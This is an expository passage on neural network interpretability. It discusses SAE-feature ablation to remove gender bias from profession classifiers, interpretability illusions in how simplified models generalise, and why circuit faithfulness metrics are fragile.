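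In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case of this with short professional biographies. They trained classifiers on top of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed using gender alone.

The researchers then applied a method they call SHIFT, first finding the SAE features that contributed most to each classifier's accuracy. They inspected the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set these features to zero and, in some cases, also retrained the last layer on the same biased data.

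The classifiers' test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often the output matched the person's profession and how often it matched the person's gender, counting each profession as the gender it went with in training. A gender figure of 50% means the output no longer depends on gender. The worst group is whichever of the four has the lowest accuracy on profession.

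| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, with the last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

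More than four fifths of the features that seemed to support the "nurse" or "professor" output were judged to be about something else, mostly gender. Testing on new female nurses and male professors would not have exposed this. The best check uses examples that separate the class from the things that usually appear with it, such as male nurses, trucks in fields and empty roads. If no such examples exist, researchers can inspect the features as Marks and colleagues did, although annotators may disagree about what a feature means.

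Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them using labelled, balanced data, which gave 88.5% accuracy on profession for Pythia and 80.8% for Gemma before retraining. Human judgement depends on features that people can understand. The researchers gave up on the same procedure with neurons because they could understand almost none of them.

Retraining only the last layer after the ablation raised Gemma's accuracy on profession from 76.0% to 95.0%, so the information had survived, but the old last layer was badly suited to the unnatural activations that the ablation produced. Researchers can use the same step to test whether a fall in accuracy means information about a class is gone. Retraining doesn't show what the original network relied on, because the new layer may use information that the old one didn't.

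### Explanations that fit only familiar data

An explanation can match a network's output on the data used to develop it and still be wrong elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations with methods that included clustering. The simplified models matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on inputs that required generalisation. On those inputs, the simplified models sometimes failed where the originals succeeded, and sometimes did better.

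A description of a truck cluster could fail in the same way. The rule "wheels plus a cargo bed means truck" might predict the network's answers on ordinary photographs but not on sketches. Researchers should check this by comparing the rule's prediction with the network's answer on each unfamiliar image, including those the network gets wrong. High accuracy on the true labels is not enough to show that the rule matches the network, since the Certified Circuits for image classes were often right where their network was wrong.

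Language-model circuits have a similar weakness. Marks and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement on new sentences. The early parts of these circuits mostly processed particular words, and the new sentences contained different words. The researchers therefore left the first third of each circuit out of the test, so their scores are evidence only for the later parts.

The scores themselves can also mislead. Marks and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

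$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average result on some measure, such as the margin, $m(C)$ is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has an average margin of 4. With mean ablation, the circuit has a margin of 3 and the empty circuit has 0, which gives a faithfulness of 0.75. With zero ablation, the same circuit might have a margin of 1 and the empty circuit −2, which gives 0.5. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

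Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. If the full model has a margin of 4 on each of two truck photographs and the circuit has margins of 8 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 1, although it matches the model on neither photograph. Comparing the margins image by image would reveal these errors.

Later work has tried to make these tests stricter. Li and Janson's optimal constants reduce the harm from misleading replacement values, and Hadad and colleagues' proofs cover a range of values, though only in small networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether a circuit responds to further damage as the full model does. The researchers removed the three main heads from the full model and from a circuit without the backups, and the resulting changes in margin differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads selected by their method to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24, while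 adding random heads resulted in a difference of 0.50.

Even this stricter test can favour the wrong parts. Selecting the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal instead completed the circuit best by this score, reducing the difference further, to 0.18. But when those heads were removed along with the three main ones, the change in the margin was less similar to the change from removing the known backups.
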